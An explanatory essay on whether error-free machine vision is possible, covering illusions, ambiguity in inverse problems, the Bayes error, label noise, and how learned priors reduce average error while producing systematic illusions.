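# Robustness and illusions in machine vision: whether perfect computer vision is possible

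## What "perfect" vision would mean and what counts as an error

Machine vision is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers work out what is in front of a camera. Toll gates use it to read number plates, and medical software uses it to look for tumours in scans. The scene is the physical arrangement of surfaces, objects and light, and the image is the grid of intensities that a camera records from it. A vision system must infer the scene from the image, although very different scenes can produce the same image. It therefore relies on a prior, which is a set of assumptions, made before it receives the image, about which scenes are likely. Designers build in some of these assumptions, and the system learns the rest from past images.

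The question of whether such a system could ever be free of error took its present form in 2007, when Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained small computer models to judge shades of grey and found that the models misjudged the same trick figures that people do. New Scientist reported the study and concluded that a robot that never errs is impossible. University College London's press release, *Virtual robots duped by illusions help to explain human vision*, was nearly as sweeping and called illusions "an inevitable consequence of evolving useful behaviour in a complex world". Techdirt's *Fooling Computers With Optical Illusions Is A Step In The Right Direction* (2007) raised the question of which other human faults computers would copy. A reader there who signed as Tom thought this silly, since at measuring light "robots have got us pretty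 well beat". Tom was right about measuring light, but the models in the study had to judge the surface that the light came from.

The 2007 coverage conflated the claim that some error is unavoidable with the claim that machines must share human illusions. Neither claim implies the other. A machine could misread scenes that people read easily, and we can infer little about a better network with a better camera from a network that copies human mistakes on a few figures. Later research on deliberate attacks added a third claim, that a system can become robust (able to keep its performance when conditions change) only by losing some accuracy. People who argue for any of these claims tend to use "error" and "perfect" as if everyone agreed on what the words mean.

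### From image to answer

A vision system takes an image and returns an answer. The answer may be an estimate, such as the share of light a surface reflects, or a label, such as "wolf". Most current systems compute the answer with a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer.

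Corney and Lotto used a small network with 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20-by-20 image, a middle layer of four units, and a single output. The output estimated the reflectance of the patch at the centre of the image, on a scale from 0 (reflects no light) to 1 (reflects all light).

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. A program shows the network an image with a known right answer, measures the error in the output, and works backwards through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce that error. It then moves all the weights a little. Corney and Lotto repeated this with 20,000 images for 150 rounds, without writing in any rule about shadows, then fixed the weights and tested the network on new images. About 79% of its estimates fell within 0.2 of the true value, and 1% were out by more than 0.5. In the paper's words, "most images were interpreted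 approximately correctly, but none perfectly".

Larger networks work on the same principle but have more complex connections. Convolutional networks look for small local patterns and combine them layer by layer, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Illusions in Humans and AI*). A vision-language model (VLM) takes image patches together with text and answers in text, so a user can ask what is written on the side of a red van instead of getting a label from a fixed list. A classifier can err only by picking the wrong label, but a VLM can also describe, in fluent detail, a van that is not there.

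### Kinds of error

The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. Suppose a system photographs a grey card of reflectance 0.50 four times and reports 0.58, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61. The average is 0.60, so the systematic error, estimated from these four readings, is 0.10, and the small scatter around the average is random error. Averaging more photographs reduces the random error but not the systematic error, though anyone who knows the systematic error can subtract it. Labels can't be averaged, but their errors can also be random or systematic. Noise in a dim frame may occasionally change a label, which is a random error, while a system that labels every husky in snow a wolf is making a systematic one.

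An illusion is one kind of systematic error. Corney and Lotto define it, based on their results, as an error that arises when the true source of an image differs from the source that experience makes most likely. By this definition, a badly calibrated sensor produces systematic error but not illusions. Corney and Lotto accept that the same operation then produces both correct and illusory answers, depending on how unusual the scene is. They also find no size of error at which a misjudgement becomes an illusion. A machine's error is a human-like illusion when people err in the same direction on the same figure.

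Hallucination is a different failure from illusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) illustrates how philosophers distinguish the two with the example of someone who has the experience of seeing a red object. If there is a red object, the person sees truly. If the object is green, the experience is an illusion, and if there is no object, it is a hallucination. In machine vision, hallucination means reported or reconstructed content that the image does not support, such as a bicycle in a VLM's description of an empty street. Researchers do not always follow this distinction. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), an early comparison of VLMs, classed as hallucination a case in which every model named a husky correctly when it saw the picture alone, but all except GPT-4 made errors when the same picture appeared among pictures of wolves.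 By the philosophers' distinction, a misnamed husky is an illusion, because the dog was in the picture.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model makes an error, although people still see the original content. The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a faint pattern is added. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described such inputs as "like optical illusions for machines", and the phrase has stuck. The comparison is loose because "adversarial" refers to how the input was made, while "illusion" refers to why the answer is wrong, so one input could be both.

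It is also difficult to decide who judges whether a model has erred. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that if an error were defined only as disagreement with people, nobody could make an adversarial example for people. They therefore treated the label people had given the unaltered picture as correct, and kept each change small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give that label.

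Finally, ambiguity is a property of the image. An ambiguous image fits two or more scenes, and there is no error until a system has to choose one of them.

### The definitions on four cases

The checker-shadow figure, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995, shows a cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark check outside the shadow (A) and a light check inside it (B) send the same amount of light to the eye, yet B looks much lighter. For example, if A reflected 30% of a light of strength 0.8 and B reflected 80% of a light of strength 0.3, each would reflect light of strength 0.24.

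Suppose a vision system answers that B is the lighter check. The answer is wrong if judged by the pixel values, which are equal, but right if judged by the checkerboard, where B is a light square. Adelson's own group, the MIT Perceptual Science Group, regards the effect as a success of the visual system, which is not good at measuring light and does not need to be. Bach's *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion* adds that people asked "which is brighter" sensibly judge the material and ignore the lighting. Scoring by pixel values therefore penalizes a system for giving the answer its users want.

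Whether "B is lighter" is an error also depends on whether the question is about the printed sheet or the board it shows, which both sides can overlook. The printed figure is a flat sheet with two patches of the same ink. If the question is about the sheet, "B is lighter" is an illusion, because the true source (ink) differs from the source that experience makes most likely (a board in shadow). The same answer is correct if the question is about a real board in a photograph.

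A straight stick half under water looks bent in a camera image because light changes direction where it leaves the water. "Bent" correctly describes the image but not the stick. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, does not count this as an illusion because it is a matter of physics and teaches us nothing about how perception works. Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, disagrees and defines an illusion as an experience that the observer can verify to be aberrant. This qualifies because anyone can pull the stick out and look.

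Neither position quite works for machines. Rogers is asking what a psychologist can learn from the stick, but a robot that closes its gripper where the stick appears to be will miss it regardless. Tyler's test suits a robot that can reach into the water or move its camera. A fixed camera with a single frame cannot verify anything, so on a strict reading of Tyler it could never have an illusion. Corney and Lotto's definition avoids both problems because it requires knowing only the true source, which an engineer can usually establish. If the system's experience makes a bent stick the most likely source of a bent outline, the error is an illusion. Experience with sticks in water, and a visible waterline in the image, could correct it.

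*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves. It was trained on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" everywhere else, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers had made it bad on purpose to see whether people would notice, and more than a third of their subjects trusted it before seeing an explanation of its answers. Pixel values can't show that calling a husky a wolf is wrong, since no intensity amounts to a wolf. Judged against the scene, the answer is wrong, and it fits the definition of an illusion exactly, because it relies on a link between snow and wolves that held in the training photographs. Yet a better choice of photographs would have prevented it. Calling an error an illusion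 therefore explains how it arose but leaves open whether it can be fixed.

The fourth case is a picture with two valid readings. The drawing that people see sometimes as a duck and sometimes as a rabbit does not show a real animal, so no actual scene could make "duck" the wrong answer. Elsayed and colleagues remark that it is hard even to define the true class of an image that is not a picture of a real object. The Necker cube is a wire outline that seems to face first one way and then the other. A photograph of a real wire cube does have a correct answer, because the wire faces one way, but a system that must name the direction and has no reason to expect one over the other will be wrong about half the time. Tyler counts such figures as illusions because a single object produces more than one percept. Rogers replies, quoting the psychologist James Gibson, that the perception is equivocal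 because "what comes to the eye is equivocal". Rogers's view fits machines better. Reporting both readings is not a mistake, and although a wrong guess is one, the image lacks the information needed to avoid it.

### Four meanings of "perfect"

The meanings of "perfect" can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A camera at a car park reads number plates, and mud covers the part of one character that would distinguish an 8 from a B. Of all the cars that would produce exactly this image, 70% have a B. The best policy is to answer B every time, which is wrong for 30% of these cars.

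Perfect vision could mean no error on any image, or it could mean the lowest error that the input allows, which statisticians call the Bayes error. The camera fails the first standard but meets the second on this image, because no program could do better from the same pixels. Applying the first standard also requires deciding whether to check answers against the pixels or the scene. Numerical answers need a tolerance too, since an estimate of reflectance will almost never match the true value exactly.

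Perfect vision could also mean vision no worse than a person's. If a camera can't read a dirty license plate, an attendant looking at the same frame won't be able to either, but an attendant who walks out and wipes the plate will. The comparison therefore depends on what the person is allowed to do and how long they have to look. Elsayed and colleagues showed people each picture for about 70 milliseconds or less, and people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs because the time was so short, so outperforming them under those conditions is a rather low standard.

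The remaining meaning of "perfect" is making no error that matters for the task. If the car park only needs to count arrivals, its camera could misread every character and still do the job perfectly. By contrast, suppose a toll road bills 200,000 vehicles a day, and its camera misreads one plate in 1,000 where clerks misread one in 100. The camera makes a tenth as many errors as people, but it still misreads 200 plates a day, and each error may send a bill to a stranger.

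The robot that New Scientist declared impossible is one that never errs on any image. A system with a single camera that must always give an answer cannot meet that standard, because mud on a number plate can hide the characters. This argument depends on information missing from the image, not on human illusions or neural networks.

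## Why an image does not settle what is in the scene

Even a clean, perfectly sharp image lacks information about the scene. Given the shapes, materials and lights in a scene, a graphics program can compute the one image that a camera would record. A vision system has to reason in the opposite direction, from the image back to the scene, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. This one has no unique solution because, as Myrov, Gorina and colleagues point out in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room and controlling it systematically*, infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced the same flat image.

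### Light and paint

The shade of a matt surface is the simplest example. The intensity that a camera records from a point on the surface is the strength of the light falling there multiplied by the surface's reflectance:

intensity = illumination × reflectance

Suppose a pixel has an intensity of 0.3, on a scale where full light has strength 1. A dark grey surface of reflectance 0.3 in full light would produce that value. So would a lighter surface of reflectance 0.6 in half light, or a pure white one of reflectance 1.0 in dim light of strength 0.3. The light can't be weaker than 0.3, because no matt surface reflects more light than it receives, but any reflectance from 0.3 to 1.0 fits equally well if the light has the matching strength. For a 20-by-20 image like those Corney and Lotto used, a system would have to recover 400 reflectances and 400 light strengths from 400 intensities.

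Comparing neighbouring pixels helps only if the system assumes something about the light. If two adjacent patches have intensities of 0.3 and 0.15, and the same light falls on both, then the first reflects twice as much as the second. The reflectances could still be 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.4 and 0.2. The light may also differ between the patches, because the change in intensity could be the edge of a shadow on a surface of uniform colour. Haze and glare create further ambiguity by adding light that never touched the surface.

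### Shape and depth

A bas-relief is a sculpture carved so shallowly that it is almost flat, yet from the front it can look fully round. In *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity* (1999), Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille show a pair of marble examples that rise only 5 centimetres from their background. They proved that every matt object has a family of flattened, stretched and tilted counterparts that look identical to it from the front, so the effect has little to do with the sculptor's skill.

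Their proof assumes distant lights and parallel lines of sight, which is roughly the situation of a camera far from a small object. Write f(x, y) for the depth of the surface at each point of the image. The counterpart has the depth

λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ is a positive number that flattens or stretches the object, and μ and ν tilt it. The brightness of a matt surface depends on the product of two vectors. One gives the direction the surface faces, scaled by its reflectance, and the other gives the direction and strength of the light. Changing the object's depth and paint multiplies the surface vector by a matrix, and one can always find a new light whose vector changes by the opposite amount. The two changes cancel, so every pixel keeps its value. To halve the depth of an evenly coloured face, for example, one would move a side light further round to the side and repaint the face so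 that parts sloping at 45 degrees were about 21% darker than parts facing the camera.

The shadows also match, whatever the material, if the light is moved. Belhumeur and his colleagues say Leonardo da Vinci overlooked this when he criticized reliefs because their shadows differ from those of sculpture in the round. Taking more photographs from the same position under other lights doesn't distinguish the two, because the relief can produce an identical image for each one. Moderate changes in depth don't even require repainting. When the researchers rendered human heads at between half and one and a half times their true depth, without changing the paint, the frontal images were too similar to tell which was which. The flattening is noticeable from the shading only when it is severe, at about a tenth of the true depth.

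Depth is just as uncertain in the Ames room, a distorted room designed by the American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr. to be viewed through a peephole. Myrov and colleagues worked out its geometry from the published plans. They start with a cubic room about 108 centimetres across, with the peephole in the middle of one wall, and move each point of the room along the straight line that joins it to the peephole. A point that lies X to the side, Y up and Z ahead appears in the image at the position X/Z, Y/Z. If all three distances are multiplied by the same factor, these ratios stay the same, and so does the image. In his plans, Ames enlarged the left wall by a factor of 1.5 and shrank the right wall to 0.75 of its size. This turns the far wall through 33.7 degrees, but the room still looks like a cube through the peephole.

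Suppose the far left corner of an Ames room is twice as far from the viewer as the far right corner. A viewer who takes the room to be a cube will then see a person in the left corner as half as tall as someone of the same height in the right corner. Myrov and colleagues show that the same kind of distortion works on any scene, including a street or a warehouse.

### The lowest error rate that the input allows

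A system can do better than pick at random among the scenes that fit an image, because some of them are more common than others. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y is the right answer given the image x. The best policy is to choose the most probable answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − max p(y | x). Averaging this over all the images that the system will meet, which the symbol E denotes, gives the Bayes error:

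Bayes error = E[1 − max p(y | x)]

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for tasks with any number of possible answers.

For the muddy number plate, where the character is a B in 70% of cases and an 8 in the rest, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 30%. Randomly answering B 70% of the time and 8 the rest would raise the error rate to 42% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on diagnosing schoolchildren's mistakes in algebra, gives the general theorem that no classifier can err less often than 1 minus the largest probability, even if it chooses partly at random.

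Suppose there is a second cue, such as another sensor, that is right 90% of the time whichever character is there and whose mistakes are independent of everything else. Out of 1,000 such cars, it is wrong for 70 of the 700 with a B and 30 of the 300 with an 8. The best policy is now to follow the cue, which gives 100 errors, or 10%. Another independent cue of the same quality would reduce the rate to 6.4%, and one more to 2.8%. The rate never reaches zero, because in a few cases all the cues will be wrong at once.

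Real cues seldom help this much. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen tend to fail at the same time, so the second adds little. In this example, a cue that was right only 60% of the time would not reduce the error, because B would still be the better guess whatever the cue indicated.

The Bayes error also depends on where the system works, since it is an average over the images that arise there. If 1% of the plates at a car park are as ambiguous as the example and the rest are perfectly legible, the Bayes error is 0.3%.

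### The argument from ambiguity

The case against error-free vision now fits into a few lines:

1. One image can fit several scenes.
2. More than one of those scenes actually occurs.
3. The system must give a single answer.
4. Therefore the system sometimes errs.

To be valid, the argument also needs the premise that the scenes call for different answers. A robot that only has to stop before it hits a wall, for example, doesn't need to know whether the wall is white paint in shadow or grey paint in the sun. With that premise the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

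Better measurements can often settle a particular property of the scene. Belhumeur and colleagues note that two ordinary perspective images from different positions are enough to recover the shape of a rigid object. But the movement between positions has to be large, because a small one gives an estimate that is sensitive to noise. If the lines of sight are parallel, a small unknown movement leaves the amount by which the object is flattened completely undetermined.

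A viewer who steps away from the peephole can likewise discover the true shape of an Ames room. James Gibson argued that the illusion weakens once people have looked at the room with both eyes from several places, but Ittelson, who documented Ames's designs, reported that it comes back when they return to one eye. Myrov and colleagues suspect that the two men may have used rooms of different shapes, since many rooms called Ames rooms don't follow the original plans. Either way, the view through the peephole contains no more information than before, so a viewer who now judges the room correctly from there is relying on memory.

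A system that controls the light can distinguish a dark surface from a shaded one. Suppose a flash adds light of strength 0.4 to the surface in the earlier example, where the pixel had intensity 0.3. If the intensity rises to 0.54, the extra 0.24 must be 0.4 times the reflectance, so the reflectance is 0.6 and the original light had strength 0.5. This works only if the system knows how strongly the flash lights the surface, which depends on distance and angle. Without that knowledge, extra lights may not help. For example, photographs taken under several lights of unknown direction leave the bas-relief ambiguity in place.

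Lidar goes further by measuring distance from the timing of laser pulses. In Communications of the ACM's *Teaching Computers with Illusions*, the neurobiologist Dale Purves remarks that people have no equivalent of laser scanners or radar and so can't measure the physical world directly. A lidar unit at the peephole of an Ames room would immediately detect that one corner is farther away than the other. But it would not recover a character under mud or show a child behind a parked van. Extra measurements rule out some of the scenes that fit an image, and whether they leave only one depends on what we are asking about the scene.

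Extra measurements can also introduce new ambiguities, as in stereo vision. A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and calculates depth from the shift in the point's position between them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that depth is inversely proportional to this shift, so precision worsens with the square of the distance. For example, if the depth in metres is 100 divided by the shift in pixels, a shift of 20 pixels puts an object at 5 metres, and an error of one pixel changes the answer by about 25 centimetres. At 50 metres the shift is only 2 pixels, and the same error gives either 33 metres or 100. Mounting the cameras further apart improves precision but leaves more places that only one of them can see.

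A more serious difficulty is finding the same point in both images. As *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) describes, all matches on a blank surface are equally poor, while a repeated pattern has several good matches, only one of which is right. For example, if a fence is 5 metres from the same pair of cameras and its posts appear 5 pixels apart, the correct shift is 20 pixels. Shifts of 15 and 25 pixels line the posts up equally well, but would put the fence at 6.7 and 4 metres respectively.

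The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) reports that repeated patterns such as stripes can mislead working systems about depth. Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found that all three kinds of system could be misled. In a driving test, a pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle register as closer than it was, enough to trigger automatic braking. An attacker could exploit this, but Rampazzi stresses that it also happens naturally, with fences and other regularly spaced objects.

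The group chose to repair the matching step instead of training models on more examples of stripes. Its software for conventional algorithms recognizes repeated patterns and keeps the system from settling on a wrong depth, and its modified AI models respond differently when such patterns appear. The announcement gives no figures for how well this works. Recognizing that several matches are equally good doesn't show which one is right, so the system still needs other information. Some newer stereo systems get it from cues within each individual image, so they rely on learned expectations. *MLG-Stereo* (2026) reports that ambiguous matches remain a common problem for current systems and proposes adding more of such learned knowledge.

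This difficulty affects thermal cameras as well as stereo vision. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) reports that heat sources in the surroundings can make a thermal camera miss a real obstacle or detect one that isn't there, without anyone tampering with the device.

The argument assumes that the rival scenes actually occur, which is false more often than the geometry suggests. Any photograph of a room could show an Ames room, but hardly anyone builds them outside museums and film sets. Even very small pictures can be almost free of ambiguity. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) cites a vision transformer that only had to decide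 whether each picture showed an animal. It got five of the 10,000 test pictures wrong, an error rate of 0.05%. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate a system can achieve without luck or having seen the answers in training, so for this task it is probably not much above 0.05%, and it may well be lower. If scenes that need different answers never produce the same image, the Bayes error is exactly zero, and the argument fails for that task.

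A vision system doesn't have to give a single answer when an image is ambiguous. If mud covers a character on a license plate, a plate reader could report "B, probability 0.7; 8, probability 0.3", which is fair whichever character is there. A system can also answer an easier question. Belhumeur and colleagues suggest that many applications don't need to resolve the bas-relief ambiguity, and that a program could recover a weaker description of shape, such as the order of surfaces in depth. That would be enough for a robot arm that has to pick up the nearer of two boxes.

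This does avoid the argument's conclusion, but only to a limited extent. A system that always lists every possibility is never wrong, but its answers are useless. The barrier must eventually either lift or stay down, and whoever uses the list to decide takes on the risk of error. A system that declines to answer and asks a person also passes the risk to that person.

So the argument proves that error is unavoidable for any system that must always answer, in any setting where scenes with different right answers produce the same input. This rules out the robot that never errs anywhere, but it doesn't establish how often errors happen. Suppose a machine sorts 1,000 parts a day, and one image in a million is ambiguous, with one answer right 70% of the time and another right 30% of the time. The best possible system would then make an unavoidable mistake about once every nine years, which is probably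 longer than the factory would keep the machine.

### When the right answer is in dispute

Measuring the unavoidable error on a real task requires correct answers to compare against. For most photographs, these answers come from people, who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

ImageNet, the collection of photographs researchers used to compare classifiers through most of the 2010s, had only one accepted label per picture, even when a picture showed several objects. Researchers who relabelled its test pictures around 2020 found that some labels were wrong and that some supposed classifier errors were reasonable names for something else in the picture. Part of the measured error rate therefore came from faults in the labelling.

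Faulty labels can create a Bayes error even when the images are unambiguous. Suppose cats and dogs never produce the same image, but the people who labelled the test pictures swapped 2% of the labels at random. A system that recognizes every animal will score 98%. The formula gives a Bayes error of 2% because it measures agreement with the labels, and a better camera would not reduce this error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends collecting several labels for each picture to estimate the lowest possible error, and using software to flag labels that are probably wrong.

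Several labels per picture give a simple way to estimate the Bayes error when there are two possible answers. If 45 people call a picture an animal and 5 do not, and if these votes reflect the true probabilities, the best answer is wrong 10% of the time. Averaging the minority's share over all the pictures gives the estimate. The CIFAR-10 test pictures have such votes from 47 to 63 people each. Khandale (2026) uses them in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* to estimate a Bayes error of 1.2% for separating animals from everything else. That is 24 times the error rate the vision transformer achieved, so it can't be the lowest possible error rate.

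Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how the images were labelled. The makers of CIFAR-10 found the photographs by searching for the name of each class and shrank them afterwards, whereas the later voters saw only the shrunken versions. Their votes therefore partly reflected how hard it is to make out a tiny picture. The network had far less difficulty with the same pixels, which suggests that the images contained much of the information the voters missed. Human disagreement measures what people can't make out, so it may greatly overstate how ambiguous an image is.

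Using a network's own probabilities instead of votes doesn't solve the problem. For the same task, Khandale estimated a Bayes error of 1.7% from a single network and 2.0% from a group of five. These estimates also depend on the temperature, a number that divides the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability. A score of 2 becomes a probability of 88% at temperature 1 and 62% at temperature 4. The network gives the same answer in both cases, but the estimated chance of error rises from 12% to 38%. Across eight tasks, varying the temperature changed Khandale's estimates of the Bayes error by factors of 56 to 980, while the networks' actual error rates stayed the same.

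The usual remedy for unreliable probabilities is calibration, which adjusts them to match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the pictures given a probability of 70% do show an animal. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone does not guarantee a good estimate of the Bayes error. If half the pictures are animals and no animal resembles a non-animal, a system that assigns 50% to every picture is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimate of 50% when the true Bayes error is zero. A method called isotonic calibration sorts the pictures by their original probabilities and then fits new ones to the known labels without changing the order. They prove that if the original order was right, the estimate from this method approaches the true Bayes error as the number of pictures grows. On CIFAR-10, it brought the inflated estimate down to a far more reasonable level.

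An engineer who wants to know how much improvement is still possible should therefore distrust a bare estimate of the Bayes error and start from the error rate of the best existing system. When that system gets only five of 10,000 pictures wrong, someone can look at all five and decide whether the system, the label or the picture is at fault.

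## How learned expectations reduce average error and cause illusions

When several scenes fit an image, the probability of each depends on how well it explains the image and how common it is. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how to combine the two.

### Bayes' rule

Let W be a possible state of the world and I the image. In the notation of *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), the rule uses these probabilities:

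P(W | I) = P(I | W) × P(W) / P(I)

P(W) is the prior probability of the scene, and P(I | W), the likelihood, is the probability that the scene would produce this image. The posterior probability P(W | I), the probability of the scene given the image, is the product of these two divided by P(I), which is the same for every scene.

Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, illustrate the rule with an elliptical outline, which could come from a tilted circle or from an ellipse that faces the viewer. Suppose a robot's camera records such an outline in a kitchen where 90% of the plates are round and 10% are oval. A round plate produces this outline 2% of the time and an oval one 6%. Multiplying each plate's share by its chance of producing the outline gives 0.018 for round and 0.006 for oval, so the plate is round with a probability of 75%. Round is more probable even though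 an oval plate is three times as likely to produce this outline, because round plates are nine times as common.

The robot should therefore answer "round" whenever it gets this outline, and it will be wrong every time the plate is oval. This error is an illusion in Corney and Lotto's sense, and it occurs even if the image is perfectly sharp. Pictures of levitating people and flying carpets produce illusions in the same way. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* explains that a dark region in these pictures happens to line up with the object and looks like its shadow. The object appears to float because a gap between an object and its shadow usually means that the object is off the ground.

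### A worked example with grey surfaces

For a quantity such as reflectance, the prior is a curve over all possible values. Suppose the reflectances of the surfaces in front of a camera follow a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. (The curve gives fewer than one surface in 1,000 an impossible reflectance, below 0 or above 1.) The strength of the light is known, so the system can convert each intensity into a reflectance reading, but sensor noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

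Write s for the true reflectance, x for the reading, m for the prior mean, and σₛ and σₓ for the standard deviations of the surfaces and the noise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to

exp[ −(s − m)² / 2σₛ² − (x − s)² / 2σₓ² ]

The most probable reflectance is the value of s that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (s − m)/σₛ² = (x − s)/σₓ², and solving for s gives

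estimate = w x + (1 − w) m, where w = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₓ²)

*The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter on perception as inference, gives the same formula. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, and the estimate has the smallest possible average squared error. With these numbers, the reading's weight w is 0.0225 / 0.0625 = 0.36 and the prior mean's weight is 0.64, so a reading of 0.95 becomes an estimate of 0.66.

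The systematic error, or bias, for a given surface is (1 − w)(m − s), which here is 0.64 × (0.5 − s). The random error has a standard deviation of 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard deviation.

| True reflectance | Average estimate | Error with the prior | Error of the raw reading |
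|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Over all surfaces, the prior reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.20 to 0.12. It improves the estimate for the roughly 95% of surfaces within about 0.29 of the mean and makes it worse for the rest.

The gain and the loss both come from moving every reading 64% of the way back to 0.5. A reading's distance from 0.5 is partly noise and partly a real difference in the surface, and the system can't separate the two from the reading alone, so it shrinks both. This reduces the average squared error from noise from 0.04 to 0.0052 but adds an average squared bias of 0.0092, for a total of 0.0144. Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff.

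The system can't exempt only the very light surfaces from the shrinking, because it has only the readings, and about 99% of the surfaces that give a reading of 0.95 are actually darker than that. Leaving those readings unchanged would improve the estimates for a few white surfaces but make the estimates for many grey ones too high.

People's judgements often show the same pattern. According to *The Bayesian brain*, estimates of the length of a line or the duration of a sound tend to move towards the average of the set. The effect is stronger when the stimulus is brief or noisy, or when people have to wait before answering. This follows from the formula, since more noise means a smaller w.

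### Motion illusions from one preference

People misjudge moving patterns in ways that seem unrelated. Faint stripes appear to move more slowly than high-contrast stripes moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. A narrow rhombus sliding horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. Researchers had proposed several rules for how the visual system combines local motions, but no single rule fitted all the results. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) replaced these rules with two assumptions, that measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast.

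Their prior is a Gaussian curve centred on zero velocity. For a grating, their estimator simplifies to

average estimated speed = true speed × G / (G + r²)

where G adds up the squares of how steeply intensity changes across the image, and r is the noise divided by the spread of velocities in the prior. Suppose G is nine times r² at full contrast, so that the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Reducing the contrast to a third divides G by nine, and the estimate falls to 50%.

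Through a small window, an observer can see only the part of a straight edge's motion that is at right angles to the edge, so each edge is compatible with a line of possible velocities. The edges of a rhombus run in two directions, giving two such lines, which cross at the true velocity. In a narrow rhombus the edges are almost parallel, so the lines nearly coincide. At low contrast, noise widens the lines into bands, which overlap along a stretch that includes slower, diagonal velocities, and these are more probable under the prior. The bands of a fat rhombus cross at a steeper angle and overlap only near the true velocity.

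Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses from narrow to fat, and the estimator closely matched the directions they reported. The estimator has one adjustable number, r, and no value of r makes narrow rhombuses easier to judge than fat ones. The estimator also reproduced earlier results that others had explained by separate mechanisms. In one, people saw certain pairs of overlapping gratings move about 55 degrees away from the true direction. In another, people reported that faint lines were moving up when they were moving down.

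The researchers adjusted r by hand for each experiment and had no direct evidence that the prior was correct. Geisler and Kersten, who welcomed the result, still called the exact shape of the prior "an educated guess". The basic model also mispredicts exactly how contrast affects perceived speed, although it does better with a realistic curve for how people perceive contrast. Weiss and colleagues proposed a further test. If r is a fixed property of each person, people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint gratings should also make larger errors about the direction of overlapping ones.

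### Lightness as a guess about light and paint

*A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions* (Murray, 2020) took the same approach to lightness, which is how light or dark a surface appears to be painted. Many pairs of reflectance and illumination maps multiply to give the same image, so the model searches for the most probable pair for each figure, drawn on a 16-by-16 grid. It assumes, among other things, that most reflectances lie between 3% and 90%, that dim light is more common than bright light, and that shadow edges are rarer and straighter than paint edges.

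In the argyle illusion, two patches that send the same amount of light to the eye look like different greys because the pattern appears to lie under bright and dim strips of light. A control figure keeps the patches' immediate surroundings but removes the impression of strips, and the illusion almost disappears. Murray's model estimates strips of light in the first figure and uniform light in the second, so it assigns the patches different reflectances only in the first.

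Murray tested the model against the judgements of about 20 people. It matched them on 8 of 11 figures and on all seven comparisons of which of two figures had the stronger effect. A rival model called ODOG, which filters the image in a way loosely based on cells in the visual cortex, matched them on all 11 figures but only two of the comparisons. For example, it predicted a stronger illusion in the argyle control than in the argyle figure. Murray's model failed on White's illusion, in which grey bars with mostly white neighbours look lighter than identical bars with mostly black neighbours. A system that attributes bright surroundings to bright light should judge the bars with mostly white neighbours to be darker.

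### Are illusions the price of optimal inference?

Results like these led many vision scientists to a general thesis, that illusions are the price of optimal inference. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. Images are noisy and ambiguous, so an accurate system must combine them with a prior.
2. The combination with the lowest average error produces systematic errors on some scenes, usually uncommon ones.
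3. Human vision comes close to this combination.
4. Human illusions are therefore a cost of seeing well, and removing them would make vision worse on average.

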